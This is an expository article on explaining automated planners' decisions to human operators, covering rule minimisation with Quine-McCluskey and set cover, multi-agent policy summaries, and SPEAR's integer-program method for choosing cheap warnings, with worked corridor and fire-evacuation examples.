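# Concise explanations of automated planning decisions for human operators

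## What does a planner decide, and what does its operator need explained?

An automated planner is an AI program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and computes which actions lead from the situation to the goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists warehouses, energy grids, air traffic control and search and rescue among the applications of planners. In many of these settings, a human operator has to approve the plan, supervise its execution or step in when something goes wrong. That is hard to do well without some idea of why the planner chose one plan over another, and the operator may have only seconds to find out.

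*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues that planners have an advantage over neural networks in explainability because they work from an explicit model of the task. By convention, these models describe what can be done, without advice on how to do it. An operator who knows the domain can therefore follow the model without knowing how the planner works.

### The planning problem

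The standard form of a planning problem, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set out, has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state, a goal, and a cost for each action. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is

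*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes the facts it makes false, then adds the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if carrying it out from the initial state ends in a state where the goal holds. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost.

For example, a rescue robot at the entrance of a building has to reach a casualty. Two corridors lead to the casualty, and rubble blocks the shorter one. Three facts describe the situation. At the start, *at entrance* and *rubble* are true, and the goal is to make *at casualty* true.

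| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost in moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | at entrance, no rubble | at casualty | at entrance | 3 |
| Take the long corridor | at entrance | at casualty | at entrance | 5 |
| Clear the rubble | at entrance, rubble | nothing | rubble | 4 |

The long corridor takes 5 moves. Clearing the rubble and then taking the short corridor takes 4 + 3 = 7 moves. A third valid plan, clearing the rubble and then taking the long corridor, takes 9 moves. Taking the long corridor without clearing the rubble is optimal.

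The operator sees a different problem. Their map shows no rubble, and they think that this robot cannot clear rubble and that a robot that could would need only 1 move to do it. On their map the short corridor is open and takes 3 moves, so a robot that sets off on a 5-move detour looks broken.

A plan is enough when actions do what the model predicts. Where outcomes are uncertain, a planner usually computes a policy instead. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a mapping from every state to the action to take in it. The policy for the corridors fits in a sentence: at the entrance, take the long corridor if there is rubble and the short one if there is none. But a problem with 30 yes-or-no facts has up to 2³⁰ states, so its policy can have more than a billion entries, far too many to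 read out to an operator.

### Why a search trace explains nothing

The most literal account of a planner's decision would be a printout of its search. For the corridor problem, a simple planner that always extends the unfinished route with the lowest total so far would log something like the following. It starts at the entrance, with rubble present, and finds two continuations, clearing the rubble at 4 and taking the long corridor at 5. It extends the clearing route first, which reaches the casualty at 7 or at 9. It then goes back to the long corridor, which reaches the casualty at 5, and stops.

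Everything in the log is true, but the operator's problem is that the map doesn't show the rubble. The log includes the rubble only as part of the starting state, which the search takes as given. This is also a toy example, and the log of a realistic search can run to millions of lines.

Translating the log into plain English does not help much. Many planners rank actions by a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Fox and colleagues point out that a faithful translation of this amounts to "because it got me closer to the goal", which one could say about nearly any action in any plan. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they lack and believe the system has.

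Their example is a plan for two planetary rovers. An operator might ask why Rover0 took the rock sample at a particular waypoint. "So that it can transmit the rock data later" is correct but useless, because the operator can already see the transmission among the plan's twelve steps. The operator probably does not know that the rock sample is the only useful job Rover0 can do. It cannot reach the waypoint where the soil sample is, and the only camera suited to the photograph is on Rover1. This reason comes from the model of the task and would be hard to find in a step-by-step account of the search.

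Builders of expert systems, which were rule-based advice programs, ran into the same problem decades ago. The first generation printed the chain of rules behind each conclusion. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) recount in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that these traces left out the system's overall goals and strategy. A second generation displayed the strategy, and later designers wanted the program to work out what the user knew and answer accordingly. Traces are still useful for debugging. Chakraborti and colleagues treat a display of the search tree as a tool for people who write planning algorithms, while end users mostly want reasons that come from the model and hold regardless of which algorithm found the plan.

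Explanation methods from machine learning do not fill the gap either, because most of them were developed for single predictions. If an image classifier labels a camera frame "blocked", software can mark the pixels that most influenced the label. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues wrote that applying this kind of technique to a policy may reveal which features of the current state influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. In the corridor example, half the reason for the detour is a 4-move clearing job that the robot never does, so highlighting parts of the current camera frame cannot reveal it.

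Baier and colleagues describe several other differences. There is more to explain: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment, including any mismatch between the agent's model and the real world. There are also more reasons to explain it, such as challenging a user or helping a team cooperate. Because planning comes before execution, things can happen that the model left out, and the agent may change its plan halfway and need to explain the change. When to explain is also an open question, because giving an explanation is another action the agent could schedule. Length is a further difference, since even a classical plan, the simplest kind of solution in the field, can have hundreds or thousands of steps.

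### The questions operators ask

Several groups have listed what people ask about plans and policies, and the lists overlap a good deal. Fox and colleagues gave six questions, all forms of "why", "why not" or "why can't you". In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that answers general and targeted queries about a robot's policy. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions about teams of robots. Their motivating case is a search-and-rescue operator who has to decide which tasks are urgent and where to send resources.

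| Question | In the corridor example | What the operator is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do that? | When does the robot take the long corridor? | The conditions that lead to the action |
| What do you do then? | What does the robot do at the entrance if there is no rubble? | The action that goes with a given situation |
| Why did you do that? | Why did the robot take the long corridor? | A purpose, or a fact about the task |
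| Why not something else? | Why not the short corridor? | The flaw or extra cost in the alternative |
| Why is there no plan? | If both corridors are blocked and the robot cannot clear them, why can it not get through? | The constraints that rule out every plan |
| Why replan now, or why not? | A door on the long corridor turns out to be locked. Does it matter? | Whether the rest of the plan depends on what has changed |

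A plain "why" is the most ambiguous of these questions. In a long plan, the operator may just have lost track of which later step an action prepares for, and then naming that step is a good answer. In a short plan, Fox and colleagues think, the operator more likely asks because they would have done something else. Researchers call that alternative a foil, and a question that compares the plan with a foil is a contrastive question. A planner can answer one by planning again with the operator's suggestion included and comparing the results. The comparison depends on the measure used, since one plan may be faster and the other cheaper. If the operator has money in mind while the planner minimised time, the answer is that they were using different measures.

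"Why is there no plan?" is technically the hardest question to answer. Planners are typically poor at proving that a problem has no solution. Even with a proof, someone has to turn an exhaustive search into a brief, transparent argument, which Fox and colleagues call extremely challenging.

The replanning questions come up during execution. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a structure. At time 215 it observes that two waypoints on its route are not connected, but its plan requires it to travel from one to the other at time 401. A short, concrete explanation for replanning is then that the connection is missing and the step at time 401 needs it.

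Other systems answer different sets of questions. *WHY* (2017) describes a program of the same name that explains a robot navigator's choices. One question it answers, "How sure are you?", is missing from the lists above. Sarwar divides the contrastive question into eight kinds, including why the plan does not replace one action with another, leave an action out or finish sooner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a conversational system for explaining plans. In its pilot study, lay users often struggled to formulate any questions, so the system suggests a few. Such difficulty is a problem for the question-and-answer approach because the operators who most need an explanation may be the least able to ask for one.

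### Three demands on an explanation

Fox and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to define a good explanation. Still, most methods in this field aim for some mix of faithfulness to the planner, brevity, and clarity to the operator.

Faithfulness can be tested. Sreedharan and colleagues, who call it soundness, say that the decision should change if the conditions stated in the explanation turn out to be false. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces collateral, the bank should withdraw its refusal. Likewise, the robot should choose the short corridor if the rubble is removed, and it does. Intelligibility covers both the explanation's vocabulary and how much reasoning it leaves to the listener.

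An explanation can easily achieve one of the three but fail at another. A full proof that a plan is optimal is completely faithful, but Sreedharan and colleagues describe such proofs as containing "gigabits" of supporting information, far too much for a person to follow, though another machine could use it. Certificates that a planning problem has no solution have much the same drawback, and Chakraborti and colleagues say they are not for end users.

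The explanation "rubble blocks the short corridor" is at the other extreme. It is five words long, passes the test above, and can be understood by anyone, but it leaves the operator believing that the robot cannot clear rubble. That belief does no harm today, but it may on the next mission if a collapsed wall blocks the only way in. Whether the short version is faithful enough depends on what the operator has to do next.

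Precision can also make an explanation harder to understand. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) gives the example of a visitor in a burning building. "There's a fire near Conference Room 3" is accurate but means nothing to a visitor who has never seen that room. The visitor can act on "The north half of the building is on fire," even though it overstates the hazard.

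Shorter explanations are often easier to understand, but not always. An MIT thesis, *Explainable AI foundations to support human-robot teaching and learning*, found that people cope well with many logical forms but have trouble with negation, both of single conditions and of whole combinations. A formula kept short by negating an "and" may therefore be harder to read than a longer one without the negation. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, start from earlier findings that explanations involve a tradeoff between understanding and mental workload.

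An operator's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for any of this. People can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they wanted to hear, so Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations make its users happy.

### Logic, and what "short" counts

Methods that compute short explanations use predicates and Boolean formulas. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a state, such as *rubble* or *at entrance*. It is communicable if it comes with a phrase in ordinary language. Tabrez and colleagues, for instance, attach "X is in the central hallway" to a predicate that tests whether X is there. A Boolean formula joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not".

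Suppose that flooding, like rubble, would send the robot down the long corridor. One way to write the rule is

(at entrance and rubble) or (at entrance and flooded)

This is an "or of ands", which logicians call disjunctive normal form. It suits explanation because one true bracket is enough to account for a decision: the robot was at the entrance and there was rubble. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, in work from 2025, use this to put a ceiling on the size of explanations, since no explanation of a "yes" need be longer than the longest bracket. The same rule also fits an "and of ors", or conjunctive normal form:

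at entrance and (rubble or flooded)

Each part joined by "and" is a clause. The two formulas are true in the same states, but the first contains four predicates and the second contains three.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the question of whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true. "(Rubble or flooded) and not rubble" is satisfiable, because it is true when "flooded" is true and "rubble" is false. Adding "and not flooded" makes it unsatisfiable. Programs called SAT solvers answer this question, usually for formulas in the "and of ors" form. If someone encodes "there is a plan with fewer than 5 moves" as a formula and a solver finds it unsatisfiable, the solver has shown that no such plan exists.

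Set cover is the problem of finding the sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element. Suppose an operator needs a warning about six rooms, and three phrases of equal weight are available. "The ground floor" covers rooms 1 to 4, "the north half" covers 1, 2 and 5, and "the south half" covers 3, 4 and 6. The obvious method is to start with the phrase that covers the most rooms, which is "the ground floor". It then needs both halves to cover rooms 5 and 6, so it uses three phrases when the two halves alone would cover all six rooms.

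Set cover and satisfiability are both NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve every case of either problem quickly (in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) would give equally quick methods for a huge class of other problems, and nobody has found one. Trying every combination of 20 phrases takes about a million checks, and 40 phrases take about a trillion. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and good solvers often finish far sooner. Still, guaranteeing the shortest possible explanation can take a lot of computation, so many methods produce a nearly shortest one instead.

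Which explanation is shortest also depends on how a method measures length. Tabrez and colleagues add up a penalty for each phrase, which can be the length of its text. Model reconciliation, which corrects the operator's picture of the task, counts corrections. Boggess and colleagues look for a minimal Boolean formula and then turn it into a sentence. Methods built on SAT solvers may count clauses, and those that explain why some goals cannot be achieved together count goals. Explanation sizes from different methods are therefore hard to compare. For example, "Rubble blocks the short corridor" is one phrase, one correction to the operator's map, or 32 characters.

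## How can many situations be summed up in one short rule?

A policy with a billion entries is too long to read out, but an operator rarely needs all of it. The question "When does the robot turn back?" concerns one action, and the states in which the robot takes that action often have something simple in common. In 2017, Hayes and Shah published a method that finds what these states have in common and describes it in a sentence. The method uses a record of the controller's behavior, so it works for neural networks as well as hand-written programs.

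### From a log to a sentence

The method has five steps:

1. The system logs the states that the controller meets and the action it chooses in each.
2. When the operator asks about an action, the system picks out the logged states in which the controller chose it. These are the target states.
3. It tests every communicable predicate on each state and writes the results as a row of ones and zeros.
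4. It looks for the shortest formula that is true for the target rows and false for the other logged rows.
5. It takes the phrase attached to each predicate in the formula and fills in a sentence template, such as "I do this when...".

Suppose a robot has three predicates, *battery low*, *smoke* and *door shut*. Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible combinations, and the robot turns back in five of them.

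| Battery low | Smoke | Door shut | Row | Turns back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 000 | no |
| no | no | yes | 001 | no |
| no | yes | no | 010 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 011 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 100 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 101 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 110 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 111 | yes |

A literal answer would give the listener 15 predicates, in five conditions of three each, starting with "the battery is not low, there is smoke and the door is shut".

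To shorten the list, the system uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which the philosopher Willard Quine published in 1952 and the engineer Edward McCluskey extended in 1956. The algorithm compares rows in pairs and merges any two that differ in exactly one place, putting a dash there because that place makes no difference. Rows 100 and 101 merge into 10-, which means "battery low and no smoke, whether or not the door is shut". Likewise, 110 and 111 merge into 11-. The rows 10- and 11- then merge into 1--, or "battery low". Row 011 merges with 111 to give -11, "smoke and door shut", which can't be merged again.

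A condition that cannot merge any further is called a prime implicant. This example has two. "Battery low" covers four target rows, and "smoke and door shut" covers two. Only "battery low" covers row 100 and only "smoke and door shut" covers row 011, so the rule needs both:

battery low or (smoke and door shut)

The robot can now answer that it turns back when the battery is low, or when there is smoke and the door is shut. This rule uses three predicates instead of 15 and is still correct for all eight rows.

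Its accuracy depends on the log, though. A minimiser can usually choose either answer for combinations that never occurred, because neither would contradict the log. Suppose the robot had never encountered smoke with an open door and a good battery (row 010). The algorithm could then merge that row with its neighbours and produce "battery low or smoke". This rule is shorter and fits the log, but it is wrong because the robot keeps driving through smoke when the door is open.

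### Where set cover comes in

The rule in the battery example needed every prime implicant. Often there are more than the rule needs, and picking the fewest that cover all the target rows is a set cover problem. It has the same form as the earlier warning example, with target rows in place of rooms and prime implicants in place of phrases.

Consider a robot with three smoke sensors, A, B and C, that calls for help whenever the sensors disagree. It does so in six of the eight possible rows, all except 000 and 111. Merging produces six prime implicants, such as "A on and B off", and each covers two rows. Three of them are enough:

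(A on and B off) or (B on and C off) or (C on and A off)

As with the rooms, a poor start makes the answer longer. A program that began with "C on and A off" and "A on and C off" would need four conditions, because no single condition covers both of the remaining rows, 010 and 101. In 2025, Tabrez and colleagues used integer programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices, for this NP-hard covering step.

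A person would explain the sensor rule in four words, "when the sensors disagree". The algorithm can do this only if someone has written a predicate for disagreement and attached that phrase to it. The shortest rule it can produce therefore depends on the vocabulary the designers supplied, and a well-chosen predicate can save more words than a better algorithm.

### Three questions and a cap

Hayes and Shah built their system to answer "when", "what" and "why not" questions. The procedure above answers "When do you turn back?" To answer "What do you do when there is smoke?", the system finds the logged states with smoke and reports the actions the controller took in them.

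A "why not" question calls for a comparison. Suppose the robot has just driven through smoke with a good battery and an open door, and the operator asks why it didn't turn back. The system looks for the shortest condition that is true now and false in every state where the robot does turn back. Here, that condition is that the battery is not low and the door is open. It leaves out smoke because smoke didn't prevent the robot from turning back.

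Even a minimal formula can be too long to listen to, so Hayes and Shah capped the number of clauses. If a formula exceeds the cap, the robot replies that it takes the action in too many contexts to describe. The operator learns very little from this reply except to ask a narrower question, but it is still more useful than a two-minute sentence.

Hayes and Shah tested the system on a delivery task, on balancing a pole and on inspecting parts, and compared its descriptions with experts' descriptions. The controllers included hand-written conditional logic and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) with either a table of values or a deep neural network. The case studies showed that one method could produce readable descriptions for all of these. However, comparing two descriptions does not measure how much of the controller's behaviour either one captures, and later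 researchers tested that more directly.

### The cost of the shortest rule

A condition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so *n* predicates give 3ⁿ possible conditions. That is 27 for three predicates, about 59,000 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Most will not be prime implicants, but the worst-case bound on the running time, 3ⁿ/ln *n*, grows almost as fast as 3ⁿ.

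Teams of robots reach these numbers quickly because each robot needs its own copy of every predicate. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) applied Hayes and Shah's method directly to teams and timed it. The method took 72 milliseconds to answer a "when" question about three search-and-rescue robots, but with four robots it had not finished after an hour. It also ran out of time with 19 warehouse robots and with nine robots gathering food.

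They solved this by dropping predicates that are irrelevant to the question. In one example, a drone and two ground vehicles have to rescue a victim, fight a fire and remove an obstacle. With six predicates per robot, or 18 in all, there are about 387 million possible conditions. Suppose the operator asks when the drone rescues the victim. The designers know that a rescue takes the drone and one ground vehicle, so the system keeps only the two predicates about the victim for each robot. That leaves six predicates and 729 possible conditions. With this filter, answering the four-robot question took 31 milliseconds and answering the 19-robot one took 3.9 seconds.

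The filter also improved the answers. Without it, the system explained that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a certain ground vehicle either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This formula is minimal and fits the data, presumably because a vehicle next to the fire is usually not next to the victim, but it would not tell an operator that a second robot is needed. The filtered version gives the real requirement, that the drone and one of the ground vehicles both detect the victim. However, someone has to specify what is relevant, and if the policy's behavior depends on the fire in some strange way, the filter will hide it.

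Another way to save time is to accept a rule that may not be the shortest. Circuit designers have the same problem, since a shorter formula needs fewer logic gates, and in the early 1980s Robert Brayton and colleagues developed a program called ESPRESSO for it. Instead of listing every prime implicant, ESPRESSO starts from a formula that already covers the target rows and drops predicates from each condition as long as the formula still excludes every wrong row. It then deletes redundant conditions, narrows the remaining ones by adding predicates back, and broadens them again by dropping different predicates. The result is usually close to the shortest formula, and the program can handle tens of variables. This is often better for an operator, because an extra condition takes only a few seconds to read, while an hour's wait makes the answer useless.

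### How faithful are the rules?

A rule that fits every row can still describe the controller badly, because each row combines many states. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting rules from the explanations, applying them to the logged states and counting how often they produced the same action as the original policy.

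In two of the four tasks that Terra and colleagues tested, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, Hayes and Shah's method gave no explanation. The predicates recorded only whether each reading was high or low. The car has two readings, position and speed, so only four combinations are possible, and in the log the policy had taken one action at least once in each of them. The minimal formula for such an action is "always", which explains nothing. Pole balancing had worked as a case study in 2017, so the predicates were probably the problem. Terra and colleagues set the thresholds automatically from the data, and a person who understands the task might have chosen more informative ones.

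The method produced explanations for landing a spacecraft and for tilting the antennas of a mobile phone network. Terra and colleagues compared these with explanations from their own method, which groups similar rows and keeps only the frequent ones.

| | Landing: Hayes and Shah | Landing: grouping | Antennas: Hayes and Shah | Antennas: grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of conditions | 56.9 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
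| Same action as the policy | 42.8% | 41.4% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| States that match no condition | 0% | 17.2% | 0% | 3.1% |

Grouping more than halved the length of the landing explanation and barely reduced overall agreement. But it did so by leaving out rare situations, and an operator who asks for an explanation may well have just seen one. Neither landing explanation describes the policy well, since a person who followed it would predict the wrong action more than half the time.

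Finer predicates made the explanations more accurate but longer. When Terra and colleagues replaced "high" and "low" with six levels, their method's average F1 score over the four tasks rose from 59 to 75, and the explanations grew from about 15 conditions to 21. (F1 is a measure of accuracy out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) So the two-level explanations were shorter partly because they ignored distinctions that the policy makes.

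Terra and colleagues used a large language model to translate the operator's question into a database query, which allows freer wording than the fixed questions of 2017. They also had three models write up the selected data as text, but the models left out some information and made mistakes, so the researchers kept the sentence templates for the answers.

### Explaining one action in one state

A rule about when the robot turns back does not include the benefit of turning back. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, published eight years before Hayes and Shah's paper, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) gave a short answer to why an action is best in a particular state. A Markov decision process is the usual model for planning with uncertain outcomes. It specifies the probability of each outcome of an action and a reward for being in each state, and the best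 policy has the highest expected total reward.

The total reward a robot can expect is the sum, over each kind of situation, of the number of times it can expect to reach that situation multiplied by the reward for it. An explanation is sufficient if the terms it mentions prove that the action is the best one, even if every situation it leaves out earns the lowest possible reward. A sufficient explanation is minimal if no other has fewer terms.

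Suppose the best action is worth 75, made up of terms worth 50, 20 and 5, the lowest reward is zero, and the next best action is worth 60. The largest term alone does not beat 60, but the two largest add up to 70, so the explanation includes those two. The shortest explanation is easy to find here because the contributions add up without overlapping, so the program can sort them and take the largest until their total exceeds the value of the next best action. This method can fail in set cover, because two large sets may contain mostly the same elements.

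Khan and colleagues tried this on a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Across 382 randomly chosen starting states, no explanation needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good, which is reasonable, since a close decision takes more justifying. Generating each explanation took about four seconds on a laptop of the time.

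The wording was less successful. One explanation for giving no prompt was that this would lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". Khan and colleagues also built a version that recommends university courses and showed its explanations to 37 students. The students could understand the explanation without further information in 59% of cases, and 65% of them found human advisers' explanations easier to follow.

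### When the order of events is uncertain

The 2022 method for teams assumes that one central policy controls all the robots. In their 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues extend the approach to teams in which each robot follows its own policy and reacts only to what is near it, as robots may have to do in a damaged building with poor radio contact. These robots have no shared clock, so nobody may know whether one robot put out the fire before or after two others reached the victim.

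They start by summarising each run of the mission in a Hasse diagram, a chart in which arrows lead from earlier tasks to later ones wherever the order is known. Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then rescues a casualty together with robot 2. Robot 2 goes on to check the stairs, while robot 3 fights a fire. The algorithm goes through the robots one at a time:

- Robot 1's record gives the arrows start → rubble → casualty.
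- Robot 2's record adds its name to the casualty task, an arrow from the start to the casualty, and an arrow from the casualty to the stairs.
- Robot 3's record gives an arrow from the start to the fire.

The algorithm then deletes any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary. It deletes the direct arrow from the start to the casualty because the path through the rubble already implies it. No path connects the fire and the casualty in either direction, so their order is unknown.

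To answer "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the casualty?", the system looks at the diagrams from many simulated runs. It marks tasks with no known order relative to the rescue as uncertain and treats them as having happened when it fills in the rows of ones and zeros. This makes it more likely to mention an unnecessary condition than to miss a real one. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then finds a minimal formula that separates the rescue from the other tasks. The final sentence uses "must" for conditions with a known order and "may" for uncertain ones. Here, the answer would be that the rubble must be cleared and the fire may need to be put out.

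The system can answer "what" questions without minimisation. When an operator asks "What happens after the rescue?", it reports the tasks that the next arrows point to as certain and the unordered tasks as possible. Here, it answers that the robots will check the stairs and may fight the fire.

The word "must" is too strong for the evidence, which is the order of events in simulated runs. A robot may always clear the rubble first even if the task doesn't require it. The templates can also produce redundant conditions. In Boggess and colleagues' example, the answer to when agents 2 and 4 do task C lists four conditions, and the first two are that agent 2 must complete task C and agent 4 must complete task C. Only the other two would be new to the operator.

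Building a diagram takes little computation. For *N* robots and *T* tasks, the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to *N*·*T*² + *T*⁴, which is under 3,000 for nine robots and seven tasks. The minimisation still has the exponential worst case described earlier, so this method also relies on people to choose the relevant predicates. In the experiments, every answer took less than a second.

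Boggess and colleagues compared the sizes of their summaries and "when" answers with those of a baseline in four simulated settings. In the fourth, robots open doors for one another by standing on pressure plates.

| Setting | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in baseline graphs | Conditions in "when" answer | Conditions in baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 must, 2 may | 54 |
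| Gathering food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 must, 11 may | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 must, 153 may | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 must, 3 may | 20 |

The contrast between 8 and 534 nodes is less impressive than it looks, because each diagram covers a single run, while the baseline's graphs cover everything the robots did in 100 runs. The algorithm also gives every diagram one node for each task plus one for the start, so the number of tasks determines its size. In search and rescue, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so a full account would take 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the operator a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here each diagram occurs only once, so none is the most frequent. However, they point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different arrow counts, which suggests that many are similar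 in structure.

The comparison with the baselines also calls for some caution, because no earlier method handled teams without central control, so Boggess and colleagues adapted two single-robot methods themselves. For the "when" answers, they applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and pooled the results. Pooling is bound to produce long answers, and a baseline designed for teams might have come closer to their method.

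Still, someone in the middle of a rescue has much less to read with 11 conditions than with 54. The warehouse answer also got shorter, but it is of little use because it lists 153 conditions that may be necessary and none that must be. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to how independently the warehouse robots work. The "what" answers were longer than the baseline's in all four settings, with 20 tasks against 10 in the warehouse, because they include what the rest of the team may do next. Even so, participants in the user study, which used smaller teams, predicted the robots' next tasks better with the new answers than with the baseline's.

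## How can a planner choose the cheapest wording, even an imprecise one?

Hayes and Shah's method looks for a rule that is true of every target state and false of all the others. A warning can be less exact. The earlier warning about the north half of the building overstates the extent of the fire but still leads a visitor out safely.

Tabrez and colleagues based a method on this kind of imprecision, SPEAR (Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards). A first version appeared as *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021). SPEAR explains the world to a person who is about to make a mistake, whereas Hayes and Shah's system explained the robot's own behaviour. It assumes the person is a competent decision-maker who is wrong about which places are good and bad, and it looks for the cheapest sentence that will correct their decisions.

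### From a wrong belief to a warning

SPEAR has five steps:

1. It estimates which rewards the person believes in, based on what they have done and what the robot has told them.
2. It simulates what the person would do with those beliefs, but keeps score with the true rewards. When the score falls to a failure threshold, it marks the state as dangerous.
3. It works out the route the person would take if they knew about the dangerous states. This is the desired route.
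4. It chooses phrases that cover every dangerous state as cheaply as possible, while trying not to cover the desired route.
5. It gives the warning and updates its estimate of the person's beliefs.

The estimate in step 1 builds on a system from *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019). Suppose a grid has a reward of 10 in the top left corner and a reward of 100 in the top right. Someone who heads for the top left probably doesn't know about the 100. The system has a separate model of behaviour for each state of knowledge (both rewards, only the 10, only the 100, or neither) and calculates how probable the person's moves are under each. With *n* rewards there are 2ⁿ such models, so ten rewards require 1,024.

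It then converts the probabilities into scores:

score of model *i* = exp(*P*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*P*ⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the probability of the observed moves under model *i*. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a model that predicts the moves perfectly scores at most *e* (about 2.7) times as much as a model that gives them zero probability. A single comparison therefore provides little evidence about which model is right, and the robot has to keep observing.

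For step 2, SPEAR's simulated evacuations gave 100 points for reaching an exit and subtracted 100 for entering a fire and 1 for each step. Eight safe steps bring the score to −8, and a ninth step into a fire brings it below −100. With a threshold of −50, that ninth square counts as dangerous.

The designers have to choose the threshold carefully. At −20, a simulated visitor would "fail" on the twentieth step of a safe walk, and SPEAR would warn people about an ordinary corridor. Tabrez and colleagues say that a poor route is not necessarily a failure, and they leave it to an expert in each domain to set the threshold.

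### The integer program

Step 4 is an integer program with one variable for each phrase *j*: *x*ⱼ is 1 if the warning includes the phrase and 0 if it does not. The program minimises

Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *L* Σₖ Σⱼ *v*ₖⱼ*x*ⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ 1 for every dangerous state *i*

*x*ⱼ ∈ {0, 1} for every phrase *j*

The first sum is the total cost of the chosen phrases, where *c*ⱼ is the cost of phrase *j*. The constraint requires at least one chosen phrase to cover each dangerous state, with *u*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if phrase *j* covers state *i* and 0 otherwise. Likewise, *v*ₖⱼ is 1 if phrase *j* covers state *k* on the desired route. The program adds a large number, *L*, each time a chosen phrase covers a state on that route.

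The penalty adds up phrase by phrase, so each phrase's total cost is its own cost plus *L* for every route state it covers. With these totals, the program is the set cover problem from the earlier example of rooms and warnings, except that the phrases no longer all have the same cost.

Suppose there are four dangerous states, two in the copy room and two in the kitchen. Both rooms are on the ground floor of the north wing. A storeroom on the floor above is not burning, and the desired route leads out through the lobby, on the ground floor of the south wing. The designers give each room name a cost of 2, because visitors may not know it, and each broad description a cost of 1. *L* is 100.

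| Warning | Dangerous states covered | Other states covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire in the copy room" | 2 of 4 | none | not allowed |
| "Fire in the copy room and in the kitchen" | 4 of 4 | none | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| "The north wing is on fire" | 4 of 4 | storeroom | 1 |
| "The ground floor is on fire" | 4 of 4 | lobby | 1 + 100 = 101 |

The program picks "the north wing is on fire". That sentence is wrong about the storeroom, but the storeroom is neither dangerous nor on the way out, so it appears in neither the constraint nor the penalty, and the error does not count against the sentence. "The ground floor is on fire" is just as short and also has only one error, but that error would keep the visitor out of the lobby.

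*L* has to be larger than the total for any ordinary combination of phrases. If *L* were 2 and the north-wing phrase did not exist, "the ground floor is on fire" would total 3 and be chosen over the accurate warning, which totals 4. The visitor would then avoid the only way out SPEAR had planned for them.

### Saying too much and too little

The phrase wrongly rules out the storeroom, and the program has no limit on such overstatements if they stay off the desired route. It would penalize a phrase that wrongly ruled out fifty empty rooms no more than one that wrongly ruled out the storeroom, provided their wording carried the same penalty. This is fine for a visitor who only wants to leave, but a rescue operator who hears the same sentence might pull a team back from the storeroom when there is a casualty inside. A small added penalty for each harmless state wrongly ruled out would make the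 program prefer the more precise of two phrases with equal wording penalties, but the published version does not include one.

SPEAR also understates the danger. It checks only the routes that the person seems likely to take, so it doesn't mention a fire in the basement if no simulated walk leads there. This often shortens the warning more than careful wording does, but the person may do something unexpected and walk into a fire that the robot could have warned them about.

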